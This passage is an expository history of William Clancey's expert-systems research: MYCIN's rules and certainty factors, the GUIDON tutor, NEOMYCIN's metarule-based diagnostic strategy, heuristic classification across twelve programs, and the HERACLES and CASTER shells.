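# William Clancey on expert knowledge: NEOMYCIN, heuristic classification and situated cognition

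## MYCIN and the knowledge missing from its rules

William J. Clancey is a computer scientist known for studying expert systems, programs that solve problems in a specialist field by applying encoded knowledge of that field. In 1975 Clancey joined the Stanford University project building MYCIN, one of the earliest expert systems, and spent the next decade working out what its medical rules contained and left out. This work led to a second medical program, NEOMYCIN, and in 1985 to an account of a reasoning pattern common to many expert systems, which Clancey named heuristic classification. By 1997, when the book *Situated Cognition* appeared, Clancey held that the rules in such programs are models written by people and should not be mistaken for the expert's own knowledge. This position combines a claim about what knowledge bases are with a claim about how human memory and action work, and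 someone can accept the first and doubt the second.

### How MYCIN worked

Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues built MYCIN in Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project, which later became the Knowledge Systems Laboratory. The program advised physicians on which organisms were probably causing a patient's infection and which drugs to prescribe. It often had to do this while the laboratory culture was still growing.

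MYCIN's knowledge base of medical rules and facts held about 450 rules by 1979, when Clancey's article *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* appeared, with several hundred more facts in tables. Each rule was a production rule, an if-then statement that draws a conclusion when its conditions hold. Clancey (1982), *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the report version of a paper published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983, gives a typical example: if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the organisms may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

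The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1 and express the rule author's judgement of how strongly the conditions speak for or against the conclusion. MYCIN counts a condition as met only if its certainty exceeds .2. It multiplies the certainty of a rule's weakest condition by the rule's own factor, so a rule with a factor of .4 whose weakest condition has a certainty of .7 contributes .28. Two positive contributions *a* and *b* to the same conclusion combine as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so further evidence moves the total towards 1 without passing it.

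MYCIN applies its rules by backward chaining. It starts from the goal of recommending a therapy, finds the rules that could achieve it, and then tries to establish their conditions, each of which becomes a goal in turn. When the rules cannot settle something, the program prompts the physician for the information. The search is exhaustive. If a rule requires the infection to be meningitis, MYCIN pursues the broader goal of identifying the infection and tries every rule that bears on that goal, in numerical order.

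At any point the physician could type WHY, and the program would print the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again printed the next rule up the chain of reasoning. This mattered to the designers because the Bayesian diagnostic programs of the time gave physicians no reasoning steps to follow.

They also kept the knowledge base separate from the interpreter, the program that applies the rules. The interpreter contained no medical knowledge, so other people could supply rules about other subjects. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes two programs built on MYCIN without its medical rules. PUFF interpreted lung-function tests, and SACON advised engineers on structural analysis.

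### Expertise as something to transfer

This design was based on the knowledge-base view of expertise, the assumption that what an expert knows is a store of facts and rules that someone can extract, write down and transfer. A knowledge engineer does the extracting by interviewing the expert and encoding the answers.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) described what the team had assumed about knowledge. They believed that experts had knowledge in their heads, that the knowledge base was an objective inventory of it, and that consultation and teaching transferred it to users and students, who lacked it. In this view, the knowledge engineer was like a priest who receives the word from above and passes it down in writing without adding anything.

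Clancey wrote that after rejecting the view, and he caricatures it somewhat, but the older documents mostly support his account. The 1979 article describes engineers interviewing experts "to extract the knowledge they use", and gives the transfer of MYCIN's expertise to students as the purpose of the new work. Clancey's own printout of the rules was labelled "What Mycin Knows". The team's practice already departed from its theory, however. Clancey recalled that considerable effort went into testing different ways for MYCIN to represent several cultures taken from one patient at different times, between 1975 and 1977. The programmers doing this were formulating medical concepts as well as recording what experts told them.

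### GUIDON and the patient aged 34

If MYCIN's rules were the expert's knowledge, a student should be able to learn from them. Shortliffe suggested a tutoring program in 1974, and Clancey made it his doctoral project. The program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979.

In a GUIDON session, the student plays the consulting physician. The program describes a patient, the student asks for more data and proposes diagnoses, and GUIDON compares both with what MYCIN asked and concluded on the same case. Clancey kept the roughly 200 tutoring rules that governed the conversation separate from the medical knowledge, and moving the tutor to SACON's engineering rules took about an hour. GUIDON was a fair test of the knowledge-base view because MYCIN's own rules had been annotated but not rewritten to make them teachable.

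In March 1979 a second-year medical student used GUIDON to work through the case of a 34-year-old man with a suspected infection, whose spinal fluid culture was still pending. When GUIDON prompted for the organisms that might be responsible, the student typed *Neisseria meningitidis*, a common cause of bacterial meningitis. GUIDON then prompted for the facts behind this, and the student typed "age". The program printed that the patient's age of 34 "is not evidence" for the conclusion.

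Yet under MYCIN's rule 507, therapy for a patient between 15 and 55 should cover *Diplococcus* and *Neisseria*. Clancey remembered being "rather surprised".

Rule 507 applies its table of ages only if the infection is meningitis, no organisms have shown up on the stained culture, the infection is bacterial, and the patient has no head injury. GUIDON judged the student by running MYCIN's rules on the data the student had received so far. MYCIN searches from the top down, establishing whether there is an infection, whether it is meningitis, and whether it is bacterial before it tries to identify the organism. At this point in the case those earlier questions were still open, so rule 507 could not apply and MYCIN had no conclusion about organisms. GUIDON would therefore have rejected any fact the student offered as evidence, because there was no conclusion for it to support.

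Later in a case, the same rule yields the opposite answer. In a sample dialogue from Clancey's 1979 article, the student names *Neisseria* once the relevant data are available, and GUIDON's response cites the patient's age and rule 507 as reasons to suspect it.

Part of the trouble is that MYCIN's notation does not distinguish a condition that carries the medical association from one that only controls when the rule applies. In rule 507, age is itself the clue. Under another rule, *Diplococcus* may be the cause if the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The medical link there is between alcoholism and the organism, and the age condition only stops the program from asking whether a child drinks. Clancey's annotations partly fixed this. They let GUIDON subtract the conditions shared by a whole family of rules and keep what was left as the "key factor", and in the March session the program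 did go on to tell the student that age would point to *Neisseria* once more was known.

That kind of repair could not fix the order of the search. The student had seen a few facts suggestive of meningitis and had jumped to a likely organism, as a physician reasonably might. MYCIN has no step in which it forms a hypothesis early and looks for facts to test it. "The very idea of a hypothesis is foreign to MYCIN," as Clancey put it. In one consultation it asked about alcoholism, which is relevant to *Diplococcus*, then asked three questions about a different organism, then returned to *Diplococcus* to ask whether the patient had lost his spleen. This sequence came from the order in which people had typed in the rules, so a student who learned diagnosis by imitating it would be learning that order.

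This is one exchange with one student, in a session that Clancey arranged to show off the program's features, so we can't tell from it how often GUIDON went wrong. I don't think the argument depends on how often it did, because the reply follows from the design and would recur whenever a student guessed ahead of the search.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey had noticed the same gap four years earlier in a much simpler rule, which was not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient less than seven years old. (The 1982 report gives the limit as eight.) In April 1975, three months into the job, he wrote an essay asking why the rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

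The reason is partly chemical and partly social. Tetracycline, an antibiotic, binds to growing bones and teeth by a process called chelation. The teeth discolour permanently, and people do not want discoloured teeth. None of this is in MYCIN. By asking what else was absent, Clancey arrived at three kinds of knowledge that surround a rule:

- **Support** is the reasons that justify the rule, here the chelation and the dislike of stained teeth.
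- **Structure** is the relations that organise the rules. Age belongs with pregnancy among the facts about a patient that can count against a drug, and those facts belong in turn to the wider class of contraindications.
- **Strategy** is the procedure that applies the rules. A physician reviews contraindications when choosing a drug. Nobody who hears that a patient is four years old begins by resolving not to prescribe tetracycline.

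Clancey interrupted physicians to find out why they had asked a question, then used the scheme to sort their answers. He classified an answer about chelation as support, "this is one of the contraindications I consider" as structure, and an explanation of when to consider contraindications as strategy.

MYCIN can apply the tetracycline rule correctly without any of the three. A program needs a condition only where cases differ, and the steps from the drug to the stained teeth are the same for every young child. Leaving them out does not change the advice. The whole knowledge base omits facts in this way. Clancey found, for example, that it nowhere states that *E. coli* is a bacterium. But a physician who types WHY can get back only rules and goals, because the program holds nothing else.

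The missing reasons were more than an oversight by the engineers. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, very often they could not, or they produced a rationale slowly and tentatively. They did not seem to go through the steps of that rationale when they used the rule.

Strategy is different because some of it is in the rules, though only implicitly. Logically, the order of two conditions joined by "and" makes no difference, but it matters in the rule about alcoholism. If the conditions were reversed, MYCIN would ask about drinking even when the patient is a small child. The rule writer's plan for the conversation is recorded only in the order of the clauses, where the explanation program cannot access it.

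Clancey saw two difficulties with writing the missing causal steps as further rules. Causal detail has no natural stopping point, and an explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. Many of the steps are also impossible to observe. Physicians usually work out how bacteria traveled from the throat to the lungs and on to the lining of the brain after they have the diagnosis, so a program that had to confirm each step before moving on would diagnose poorly. Clancey concluded that support needs its own representation, partly redundant with the rules, whereas strategy and structure can be removed from the rules altogether.

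Clancey showed that explanations of this kind were feasible on a small scale. A demonstration program restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism gives organisms from the mouth and throat access to the lungs and leaves the patient more susceptible.

### Knowing when to break a rule

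Clancey argued that the missing knowledge matters for treating patients, as well as for students and anyone who wants an explanation. As he put it, "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it." If tetracycline is the only drug available for an infection that might kill a child, a physician who knows that the rule exists to protect teeth can set it aside, knowing that the drug may damage the child's teeth but will not be fatal.

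A rule author can handle this exception by adding the clause "unless no other drug is available", because someone has now thought of it. Clancey's other example is harder to handle that way. A fungal meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not made the trip, because freak winds had carried the organism to them. A physician who understands how the disease spreads can use that understanding to explain the new cases, while a program with only a rule about travel has no such understanding to draw on.

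Both examples are illustrations, and Clancey did not compare MYCIN with physicians on unusual cases. The rule authors believed that MYCIN performed well without the extra knowledge, and several formal evaluations of its advice supported this belief. The examples show only that MYCIN cannot detect when a rule no longer makes sense in a case its authors did not foresee.

Clancey used the same scheme to analyze six other programs, in fields from chemistry to speech understanding, and found that none of them used support knowledge in its reasoning either. One of the six was NEOMYCIN, his own reconstruction of MYCIN, which addressed strategy and structure but not support.

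## How NEOMYCIN separated diagnostic strategy from medical facts

NEOMYCIN was meant to give a tutoring program better material to teach from than MYCIN's rules. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) introduced the program in *NEOMYCIN* by analyzing a single MYCIN rule, which connects alcoholism with *Diplococcus*.

### The alcoholism rule taken apart

The full rule is that if the infection is meningitis, the meningitis is bacterial, only circumstantial evidence is available, the patient is at least 17, and the patient is an alcoholic, then there is suggestive evidence that *Diplococcus pneumoniae* is causing the meningitis. The first four conditions only control when MYCIN uses the rule.

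The conditions about meningitis and bacteria contain a hierarchy of diseases. MYCIN works down it only because the conditions are in that order, and has no record that each disease is a kind of the one before. Some categories that physicians find useful, such as acute and chronic meningitis, are missing. NEOMYCIN has an explicit taxonomy of diseases, arranged by cause, and a separate procedure for moving through it.

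The condition about circumstantial evidence reflects a principle for weighing evidence. If a laboratory culture shows visible organisms, this rule does not apply, and a companion rule gives the patient's alcoholism less weight. MYCIN repeats this arrangement in 40 pairs of rules, but the principle remains implicit. NEOMYCIN puts the principle in separate rules for combining circumstantial and laboratory evidence.

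In NEOMYCIN, the age condition that stops MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks becomes a screening rule, a general fact about which questions are worth asking. The rest of the rule is the link between alcoholism and *Diplococcus*. Clancey and Letsinger stored the reasons for such links as text, which the program could use in explanations but did not reason with.

A physician who consults MYCIN has already suspected meningitis and ordered a culture. A student needs to learn how to get to that point, so reorganizing MYCIN's rules was not enough. NEOMYCIN starts from complaints such as headache and fever, and its taxonomy includes other possible causes, such as tumours and poisoning. With this many possibilities, MYCIN's exhaustive top-down search is no longer practical.

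### The parts of the program

NEOMYCIN's medical knowledge includes four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example | When the program applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Raised pressure in the brain causes double vision | At once if the link is strong, or later when tracing an internal condition back to its causes |
| Trigger | A stiff neck and a headache suggest meningitis | As soon as the user reports one of the findings; the program can then ask about the other |
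| Data-to-hypothesis | Leukemia suggests a fungal meningitis | For circumstantial data, only when the disease or a broader class containing it is under consideration |
| Screening | A patient who is not immunosuppressed does not have leukemia | Before asking the user about the specific fact |

The program also describes diseases as processes with a location, an extent and a course over time. The entry for brain abscess, for example, gives its extent as "focal" (confined to one place) and includes the question that would establish this. The program can use these descriptions to compare diseases from different branches of its taxonomy. Other entries list follow-up questions, such as when a symptom began and whether it has become worse.

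The hypotheses under consideration make up the differential. When the program finds evidence for a specific form of a disease, that form replaces the general one in the differential. In the 1985 version, a hypothesis joined the differential when its certainty reached .2 and left if its certainty fell below that.

NEOMYCIN's diagnostic strategy is written as metarules, which are rules for conducting a diagnosis that mention no particular disease or symptom. Under a typical metarule, if two hypotheses on the differential differ in some feature of the disease process, the program asks a question that separates them. The program fills in the metarule's variables by looking up diseases and features in its medical knowledge. Randall Davis had earlier designed metarules for controlling MYCIN's reasoning, but these still mixed medical facts with procedure.

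NEOMYCIN groups its metarules into tasks, such as testing a hypothesis. In many tasks the program tries the metarules in order, returns to the top of the list whenever one succeeds, and stops when none does. A task can also have an end condition, which its subtasks inherit. If a new finding puts an unexpected disease on the differential, the program can abandon several levels of unfinished work and reconsider where to look.

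### What Tim Beckett's teaching supplied

Clancey and Letsinger found the strategy the hardest part to design. In 1980 they began working with Tim Beckett, a physician Shortliffe had recommended, who was known at Stanford as a good teacher. They taped interviews in which Beckett worked through cases, and classes in which students questioned a classmate pretending to be ill.

Clancey (1985) describes the interview method in *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*. Beckett received a brief description of a patient and could ask for any further information. Before answering a question, the interviewer tried to find out why Beckett had thought to ask it, since Beckett might otherwise justify it with ideas he formed after hearing the answer.

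In one case, a 15-year-old girl had had headache, nausea and vomiting for two weeks and had recently developed double vision. Beckett considered a mass in the brain and chronic meningitis. He asked whether one side of her body was weaker than the other, which would point to a problem in one place, and whether she had a fever, which would point to an infection. He turned to particular infections only after these questions, asking about tuberculosis and about travel through California's Central Valley, where people catch a fungal infection.

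The questions about weakness and fever belong to the task that Clancey called "group and differentiate". The complaint usually suggests a disease somewhere in the middle of the taxonomy, and in this task the program moves up from there to decide which broad categories to consider. In the 1985 version, if everything on the differential falls in one top-level category, the program tests that category. Otherwise it looks for a process feature that separates two hypotheses, and then for any top-level category it has not yet tested.

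"Explore and refine" moves down the disease taxonomy, as Beckett did when he turned to tuberculosis. The program switches to another hypothesis if one has become more likely than the current focus. Otherwise it pursues, in order of preference, a more specific form of the current disease, a neighbouring disease in the taxonomy, or anything else left on the differential. If a new hypothesis widens the differential, the program goes back to grouping.

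Beckett gave this kind of advice in class, often without medical terms. He warned one student against "leaving out the important things on top". When students asked whether gargling helped a sore throat, he wanted to know if the answer would help them choose between diagnoses.

The strategy in NEOMYCIN's metarules was a model that Clancey constructed using Beckett's teaching as evidence, rather than a transcript of it. He inferred much of the search procedure from the pattern of Beckett's questions. Most of his confidence that the procedure was complete came from mathematical considerations Beckett never mentioned: the program had to get the right answer into the differential, if only as a broad category, and then narrow the set.

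### From leukemia to cryptococcus

Clancey and Letsinger traced a simple version of the program, with only one or two rules for most hypotheses, as it took the history of Mike, a four-year-old with double vision. The double vision triggered the hypothesis of meningitis, with a certainty of .7, and a question about how long the neurological signs had lasted. The answer of 13 days favoured chronic meningitis. Double vision also suggested raised pressure in the brain, which in turn suggested a mass. When the user added that Mike had a headache, a trigger rule prompted a question about a stiff neck, and the answer "yes" raised the certainty of meningitis from .7 to .91.

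The program then asked about fever, to test for infection, and about focal signs, to distinguish a brain abscess from chronic meningitis. Mike had a fever but no focal signs. The program moved down to particular kinds of chronic meningitis, first tuberculosis and then fungal infections, where it considered cryptococcus.

One rule connects cryptococcus with leukemia, so the program had to determine whether Mike had leukemia. Under the screening rules, a patient who is not immunosuppressed does not have leukemia, and a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection) is not immunosuppressed. The program chained backward through these rules to the broadest question. Instead of asking about leukemia directly, it asked whether Mike was a compromised host, giving alcoholism, sickle-cell disease and immunosuppression as examples.

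A "no" would have ruled out both immunosuppression and leukemia. The user answered "yes", so the program asked whether Mike was immunosuppressed, and the user typed "leukemia". That settled the original question, and the rule concluded cryptococcus with a certainty of .3.

This is weak evidence, and the trace ends before any laboratory tests, so the case does not show that NEOMYCIN could reach a correct diagnosis. But it does show a change in the questioning. Alcoholism, which had its own condition in the MYCIN rule, is now one example in a general question. A physician can explain that question to a student without mentioning *Diplococcus*, because weakened defences widen the range of possible causes. However, the general question saves effort only if the answer is usually "no", and in Mike's case it added a step.

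The 1981 version of NEOMYCIN chained backward through medical rules only during screening, and according to an editor's note in the paper's 1984 reprint, metarules later replaced this chaining. By 1986 Clancey reported that NEOMYCIN had no backward chaining of rules, because metarules controlled every request for data and every inference. When the program needed a fact that was itself a disease, for instance, it now called the task for testing a hypothesis.

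The team also rewrote the metarules' conditions in a logical notation so that other programs could examine them and work out why a rule had failed. Running the procedure itself in logic made NEOMYCIN about ten times slower, so they kept the original interpreter and compiled the conditions into ordinary program code.

The 1986 version of NEOMYCIN had about 170 relations, such as "causes" and "is a follow-up question for", and 75 metarules grouped into 29 tasks. In August 1985, the count was 80 metarules and 45 tasks. The difference may come from revisions or a different way of counting.

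### How well it worked

The 1981 paper reports that preliminary runs gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions, without giving the number of cases or questions. By 1985 the team had run NEOMYCIN on ten cases from an earlier blinded evaluation of MYCIN. Clancey described its conclusions as "reasonably close" to MYCIN's, again without a score. He also wrote that NEOMYCIN solved problems "at least as well as MYCIN", but reasonably close conclusions on ten cases are not enough to establish that.

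Those cases were also a poor test of what was new in NEOMYCIN. MYCIN starts with the information that the patient has meningitis, whereas NEOMYCIN was supposed to recognize meningitis among other causes of a headache. Clancey mainly tested this by running cases that began with similar complaints but had different correct diagnoses. He reported no results from them and acknowledged that he could not yet describe "formal, completed experiments".

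He had more success finding errors by reasoning about the design. While checking whether the program would always find the right diagnosis, he discovered that it never looked upward from certain hypotheses about internal conditions, such as a mass in the brain, because a metarule was missing.

Diane Hasling, Glenn Rennels and Clancey wrote a program that answered WHY questions in terms of NEOMYCIN's tasks. It mentioned a task when the focus changed, for example from a list of hypotheses to one of them, and skipped routine steps such as applying a rule. Clancey's own impression was that the wording was "apparently close" to Beckett's. He proposed a much harder test, predicting from the model when Beckett would interrupt a student and what he would say, but this needed more classroom cases within NEOMYCIN's area of medicine. The new tutoring programs were still under development in 1986, and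 neither the 1985 report nor the 1986 review gives results from a formal test of explanation or teaching.

### Interpreting a student's questions

GUIDON had failed to recognize a reasonable guess because it could compare students only with MYCIN's search. With an explicit strategy, a program could try to work out what a student was doing. David Wilkins developed ODYSSEUS, which took a student's sequence of questions and listed the tasks and hypotheses that could have led to each one. In a published example, a question about seizures could have been a test for a mass in the brain, bleeding around the brain, or meningitis. ODYSSEUS used the surrounding questions to conclude that the student was testing for meningitis as part of an attempt to group and differentiate hypotheses. A question about fever in the same sequence still had three consistent interpretations.

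The team tested ODYSSEUS on "synthetic" students, which were copies of NEOMYCIN with deliberate changes to their medical knowledge. Knowing what it had changed, the team could check whether ODYSSEUS found the difference. In 1986 Clancey described this evaluation as in progress and gave no success rate. Even a high rate would not have resolved the main uncertainty, which is whether ODYSSEUS works on real students. Unlike the synthetic students, they may not follow NEOMYCIN's strategy.

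The students who asked about gargling illustrate the difficulty. They may have been following a sound strategy, asking for details of a symptom, without knowing which details are useful for a sore throat. Or they may have had no hypothesis and been asking questions in the hope of finding one. Their questions fit both explanations, and Clancey conceded that the possible interpretations become endless once the student's strategy may also be wrong. Beckett's best student did follow the procedure that Beckett taught, but that was only one student, and the team had based the model on Beckett.

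### Limits and later corrections

Clancey and Letsinger presented NEOMYCIN as an incomplete account of diagnosis. Its simple causal network would not scale to all of internal medicine, where the chains from symptom to disease are long. They did not yet understand how a physician resumes an interrupted line of thought, or how urgency, cost and human values affect the choice of questions. The 1985 report adds that the program assumed a single disorder of a familiar kind, which Clancey knew was not always true. The program also could not withdraw a conclusion.

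Another limit resembles the original complaint about MYCIN. Clancey had taken the strategy out of the order of MYCIN's conditions and stated it in metarules, but the order of the metarules also matters, and the program does not include the reasons for it. When testing a hypothesis, for example, NEOMYCIN looks first for findings that trigger it and then for its causal precursors, such as exposure to an infection. Clancey could explain this order as a way to get strong evidence early, but NEOMYCIN could not. In 1985 he was adding notes to the model to record some of these reasons.

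By 1993 Clancey had doubts about how much this kind of rewriting achieves. MYCIN puts the age condition before the alcoholism condition, while a separate rule could state that a young child is probably not an alcoholic. MYCIN does not understand what alcoholism is in either case, so he asked in what sense the separate rule made the meaning more explicit. The separate rule is still useful in practice because an explanation or tutoring program can find it and use it.

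He also corrected his description of the strategy from "domain-independent" to "domain-general", because he thought the first term had led some people to belittle the idea of separating strategy from facts. The metarules are general because they use variables where MYCIN's rules have medical terms. Clancey's group tried this out informally by teaching the strategy to research assistants who were debugging software, where "Has the patient undergone surgery?" became "Has this program been edited since it last worked?" But the strategy depends on a hierarchy of familiar faults. Diagnosing an electronic circuit often means working back through its components instead, and NEOMYCIN had no procedure for that.

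Clancey's other correction was that spelling out when a strategy applies can make a program less robust. NEOMYCIN has a metarule for asking the general question first, as it did when it asked whether Mike was a compromised host. A designer could instead make the program check for the circumstances that justify this order, for example that the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need information on how common each finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. It would also skip the general question whenever those conditions did not hold, even if the question might still help.

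## Heuristic classification as a method of expert reasoning

NEOMYCIN's strategy contains no references to diseases, and in late 1983 Clancey began to ask what it could do outside medicine. While teaching the approach to AI students, he found that he could describe other programs in the same terms. For example, a program that chooses wines to go with meals has much the same structure as one that matches diseases to patients. Clancey first described this shared structure in *Classification Problem Solving* (1984) and gave it its lasting name in *Heuristic Classification* (1985).

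People usually described expert systems by their application ("diagnosis") or their notation ("rule-based"). Clancey found the application labels too general, and the notation labels didn't show what problem a program solved. He wanted what Allen Newell called a knowledge-level description, which specifies the knowledge a program contains and the conclusions it can reach, regardless of its programming language.

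### From a blood count to *E. coli*

In simple classification, a problem solver identifies something unknown as a member of a known class, as people do when they look up a plant in a guidebook. MYCIN does this when it matches a laboratory report of a rod-shaped, Gram-negative organism (one that does not hold a standard stain) to a class in its hierarchy of bacteria. The program can only select from a list of solutions drawn up in advance, and the right answer may not be on it.

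The program often has to abstract the data first, because they do not directly match the features of any solution. Clancey found three ways of doing this. Definitional abstraction applies the essential features of a concept; for example, a structure that is a one-dimensional network has the shape of a beam. Qualitative abstraction compares a number with what is normal, so an adult's white-cell count below 2,500 becomes "low". Generalization moves up a hierarchy, for instance from "judge" to "educated person". Designers choose the thresholds and conditions so that the program can draw these conclusions with certainty.

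Heuristic classification adds a direct link from one hierarchy to another, such as from kinds of patient to kinds of disease. The program then refines the result by moving down to a more specific class. Clancey's main example is a chain from MYCIN:

| Inference | Relation |
|---|---|
| White-cell count below 2,500 → low count | Qualitative abstraction |
| Low count → leukopenia (a shortage of white blood cells) | Definition |
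| Leukopenia → immunosuppressed patient | Generalization |
| Immunosuppressed patient → compromised host | Generalization |
| Compromised host → gram-negative infection | Heuristic |
| Gram-negative infection → *E. coli* infection | Refinement to a subtype |

The uncertain step is the heuristic, from compromised host to gram-negative infection. It leaves out the causal steps between weakened defences and this class of bacteria, and those steps may not hold for a particular patient. Clancey's clearest illustration is a geologist who sees goldfields flowers and infers that there is serpentine rock near the surface. The inference works because the rock contains nutrients that help goldfields grow, but the geologist can use the rule without thinking about nutrients.

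A heuristic reduces search by letting the program skip the intermediate steps and go straight from the data it has to the kind of conclusion it needs. A link between broad classes also covers many particular cases.

The other steps are less certain than their labels imply. Clancey conceded that the definition of leukopenia is "soft", because a normal white blood cell count depends on what else is happening to the patient. In the last step, the program cannot simply deduce *E. coli*, because evidence for a gram-negative infection is only indirect evidence for it. The program needs further facts, such as the appearance of an organism in a culture, to choose between the subtypes.

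### The twelve programs

Clancey based the pattern on twelve programs, ten of them rule-based. Five of the ten (MYCIN, PUFF, SACON, CLOT and HEADMED) belonged to the EMYCIN family, named after MYCIN's interpreter without the medical rules. The other five, including WINE, BANKER and the Drilling Advisor, came from Teknowledge, a company that let Clancey study a variety of expert systems.

This is a narrow base for a claim about expert systems in general. EMYCIN works backward from a list of possible conclusions, so a program written in it tends to select from a list. Clancey recommended EMYCIN for heuristic classification partly for this reason. The idea also came from MYCIN. After finishing the 1985 paper, Clancey was surprised to find an early version of the pattern in a diagram from his previous study of MYCIN's rules.

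The other two programs, GRUNDY and SOPHIE III, are better evidence because they did not come from either group. SOPHIE III finds the faulty component in an electronic circuit. It abstracts a voltage of more than 31 volts to "high", links this to the behaviour of one module, and narrows that down to a fault in a particular transistor. The solutions on its list are related by cause rather than type, and the program keeps track of the assumptions behind each inference, but it still uses the same steps of abstraction, heuristic link and refinement.

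Clancey allowed programs to omit abstraction or refinement, or to run several classifications in a row, which makes the pattern easier to find. But he did not count DART, another program for diagnosing circuits, as heuristic classification, because it selects a faulty part from a list without experience-based knowledge of typical faults. The twelve programs show that the method recurs in fields as different as infectious disease and drilling, but not how common it is, because Clancey studied the programs he had access to.

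Clancey also saw a match with a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, which found that physics experts abstract features from a problem and use them to choose a principle. The match makes it less likely that the pattern is only a by-product of EMYCIN. But he warned in a footnote that human memory differs from a knowledge base, since remembering an earlier solution may involve reconstructing it.

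### What the analysis revealed about GRUNDY

GRUNDY, which Elaine Rich described in 1979, models a librarian who classifies a reader and then selects a book. It infers that a reader who watches no television is probably educated, and that an educated person will probably like a book with an intelligent main character, such as *Earth Angels*. Both inferences are heuristic, the first from behaviour to a type of person and the second from a type of person to a type of book.

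When Clancey laid out these steps, he found that the program mixed the two classifications. A fast plot is a feature of a book, but GRUNDY stored "likes fast plots" as a feature of a type of person. This matters because the program was meant to learn better stereotypes of people, and it refined its view of a reader when the reader rejected a suggestion. A rejection may mean that GRUNDY has misjudged the reader, described the book badly, or wrongly assumed that this type of person likes such books. If the program does not separate these possible errors, it is hard for it to correct the right one.

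Clancey concluded that GRUNDY should also learn better descriptions of books and better heuristics. This criticism is useful, and someone looking at the code could easily miss it. He did not rebuild the program, so we don't know how much these changes would have improved its recommendations.

According to Clancey, colleagues had talked about the SACON program for five or six years, but few understood it until they saw it analyzed this way. SACON uses about half a dozen rules of thumb to predict how a structure will behave under stress, and then selects from about 30 combinations of analysis programs. MYCIN selects from a similar number of organisms, and Clancey suggested keeping this number in mind when deciding whether heuristic classification suits a problem.

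### A method rather than a kind of problem

In 1984 Clancey wrote about "classification problems", but he dropped the phrase in 1985 because the same problem can often be solved by more than one method. For example, John McDermott's program R1 takes a customer's order for a computer and works out how to arrange the components. It constructs each arrangement because listing them all in advance is impractical. But if the manufacturer offered only a fixed set of designs, a program could solve the configuration problem by classification, matching each order to one of those designs.

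A physician may be able to diagnose a single disease by selecting it from a list, but a patient can have several diseases that interact, and there are too many combinations to list. Harry Pople concluded that in INTERNIST, a diagnostic program for internal medicine, classification could handle only routine cases. Whether selection works depends partly on experience, because an experienced problem solver knows more solutions to select from.

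To construct a solution, a program needs somewhere to keep the unfinished solution and operators for adding to it. HASP, which interpreted ocean surveillance signals, had an operator that attached a new signal to an earlier one, with a certainty of .5, if less than thirty minutes had passed. This extended its model of where a vessel was. MYCIN used both selection and construction, selecting organisms from a list but generating combinations of drugs. Clancey pointed out that GRUNDY would have to write a new book to construct a solution.

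Clancey had separated methods from problems, so he needed another way to classify the problems. Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues had listed ten types in 1983, but some of them overlapped. Diagnosis, for instance, meant inferring malfunctions from observations, which includes interpreting the observations. Clancey instead classified problems by what people can do to or with a system, meaning a set of interacting objects that turns inputs into outputs. His examples of systems included a molecule, a computer program and a university.

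Some operations construct a system. People specify the constraints on it, design it by configuring its parts or planning a process, and assemble it. Modifying a system is a form of reassembly. Other operations interpret a working system, and Clancey defined these by what is unknown:

- If the system is unknown, the task is to **identify** it from its inputs and outputs.
- If the output is unknown, the task is to **predict** it.
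- If the input is unknown, the task is to **control** the system by finding an input that produces the desired output.

Monitoring and diagnosis are forms of identification that compare the actual system with a standard one. Most expert systems perform several operations in sequence. For example, MYCIN monitors the patient's state, diagnoses the disease, identifies the bacteria and then modifies the patient's body with drugs. Clancey thought heuristic classification was particularly suited to interpreting a familiar system, because the problem solver already knows its possible states and faults.

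The labels for what a program does depend on the analyst's purpose. OCEAN, a Teknowledge product that checks computer configurations, could count as monitoring the human designer or as configuring the computer. Clancey chose configuring because the program was not built to understand or correct the designer's reasoning.

### HERACLES and the foundry

HERACLES (roughly, "Heuristic Classification Shell") is the general tool that Clancey's group derived from NEOMYCIN. EMYCIN had kept only MYCIN's interpreter, but HERACLES also kept NEOMYCIN's tasks and metarules, so someone building a new program starts with a diagnostic strategy they can modify.

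The new model also exposed weaknesses in NEOMYCIN, to Clancey's "chagrin". The team had to add qualitative abstractions that MYCIN had left out, and they realized their way of representing diseases as classes was inadequate.

Clancey and Tim Thompson, of the Westinghouse research centre, tried the tool on sand casting, in which workers pour molten metal into a sand mould. They evaluated the resulting program, CASTER, in *A Qualitative Modeling Shell for Process Diagnosis* (Thompson and Clancey, 1986). If a piece of iron has shrinkage cavities, CASTER reasons back to what might have gone wrong inside the mould: the flow of metal shut off, the mould broke and leaked, or no metal was left to feed it. It then traces the fault to a stage of manufacturing, such as designing the pattern or melting the metal. NEOMYCIN reasons in the same two steps, from symptom to internal state to disease.

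The work on CASTER led to practical advice about causal networks. A knowledge engineer should never make one substance the direct cause of another, because there is always a process in between. It also helps to work backward from the possible repairs, since a distinction between causes is useful only if it affects the repair. NEOMYCIN already followed this principle when it did not try to determine the type of viral meningitis, because the treatment was the same for all types.

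CASTER shows that a strategy developed for medicine could be applied in a foundry. But both programs do diagnosis, so CASTER did not test whether HERACLES could also recommend books or wines. Clancey's 1986 review describes what the team learned but gives no figures for CASTER's accuracy. In it, Clancey called HERACLES an evolving idea and "not a completed tool". A year earlier, he had listed things still to be delivered, including a demonstration that thinking in terms of heuristic classification makes expert systems easier to build.

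### A diagnosis as an argument about one patient

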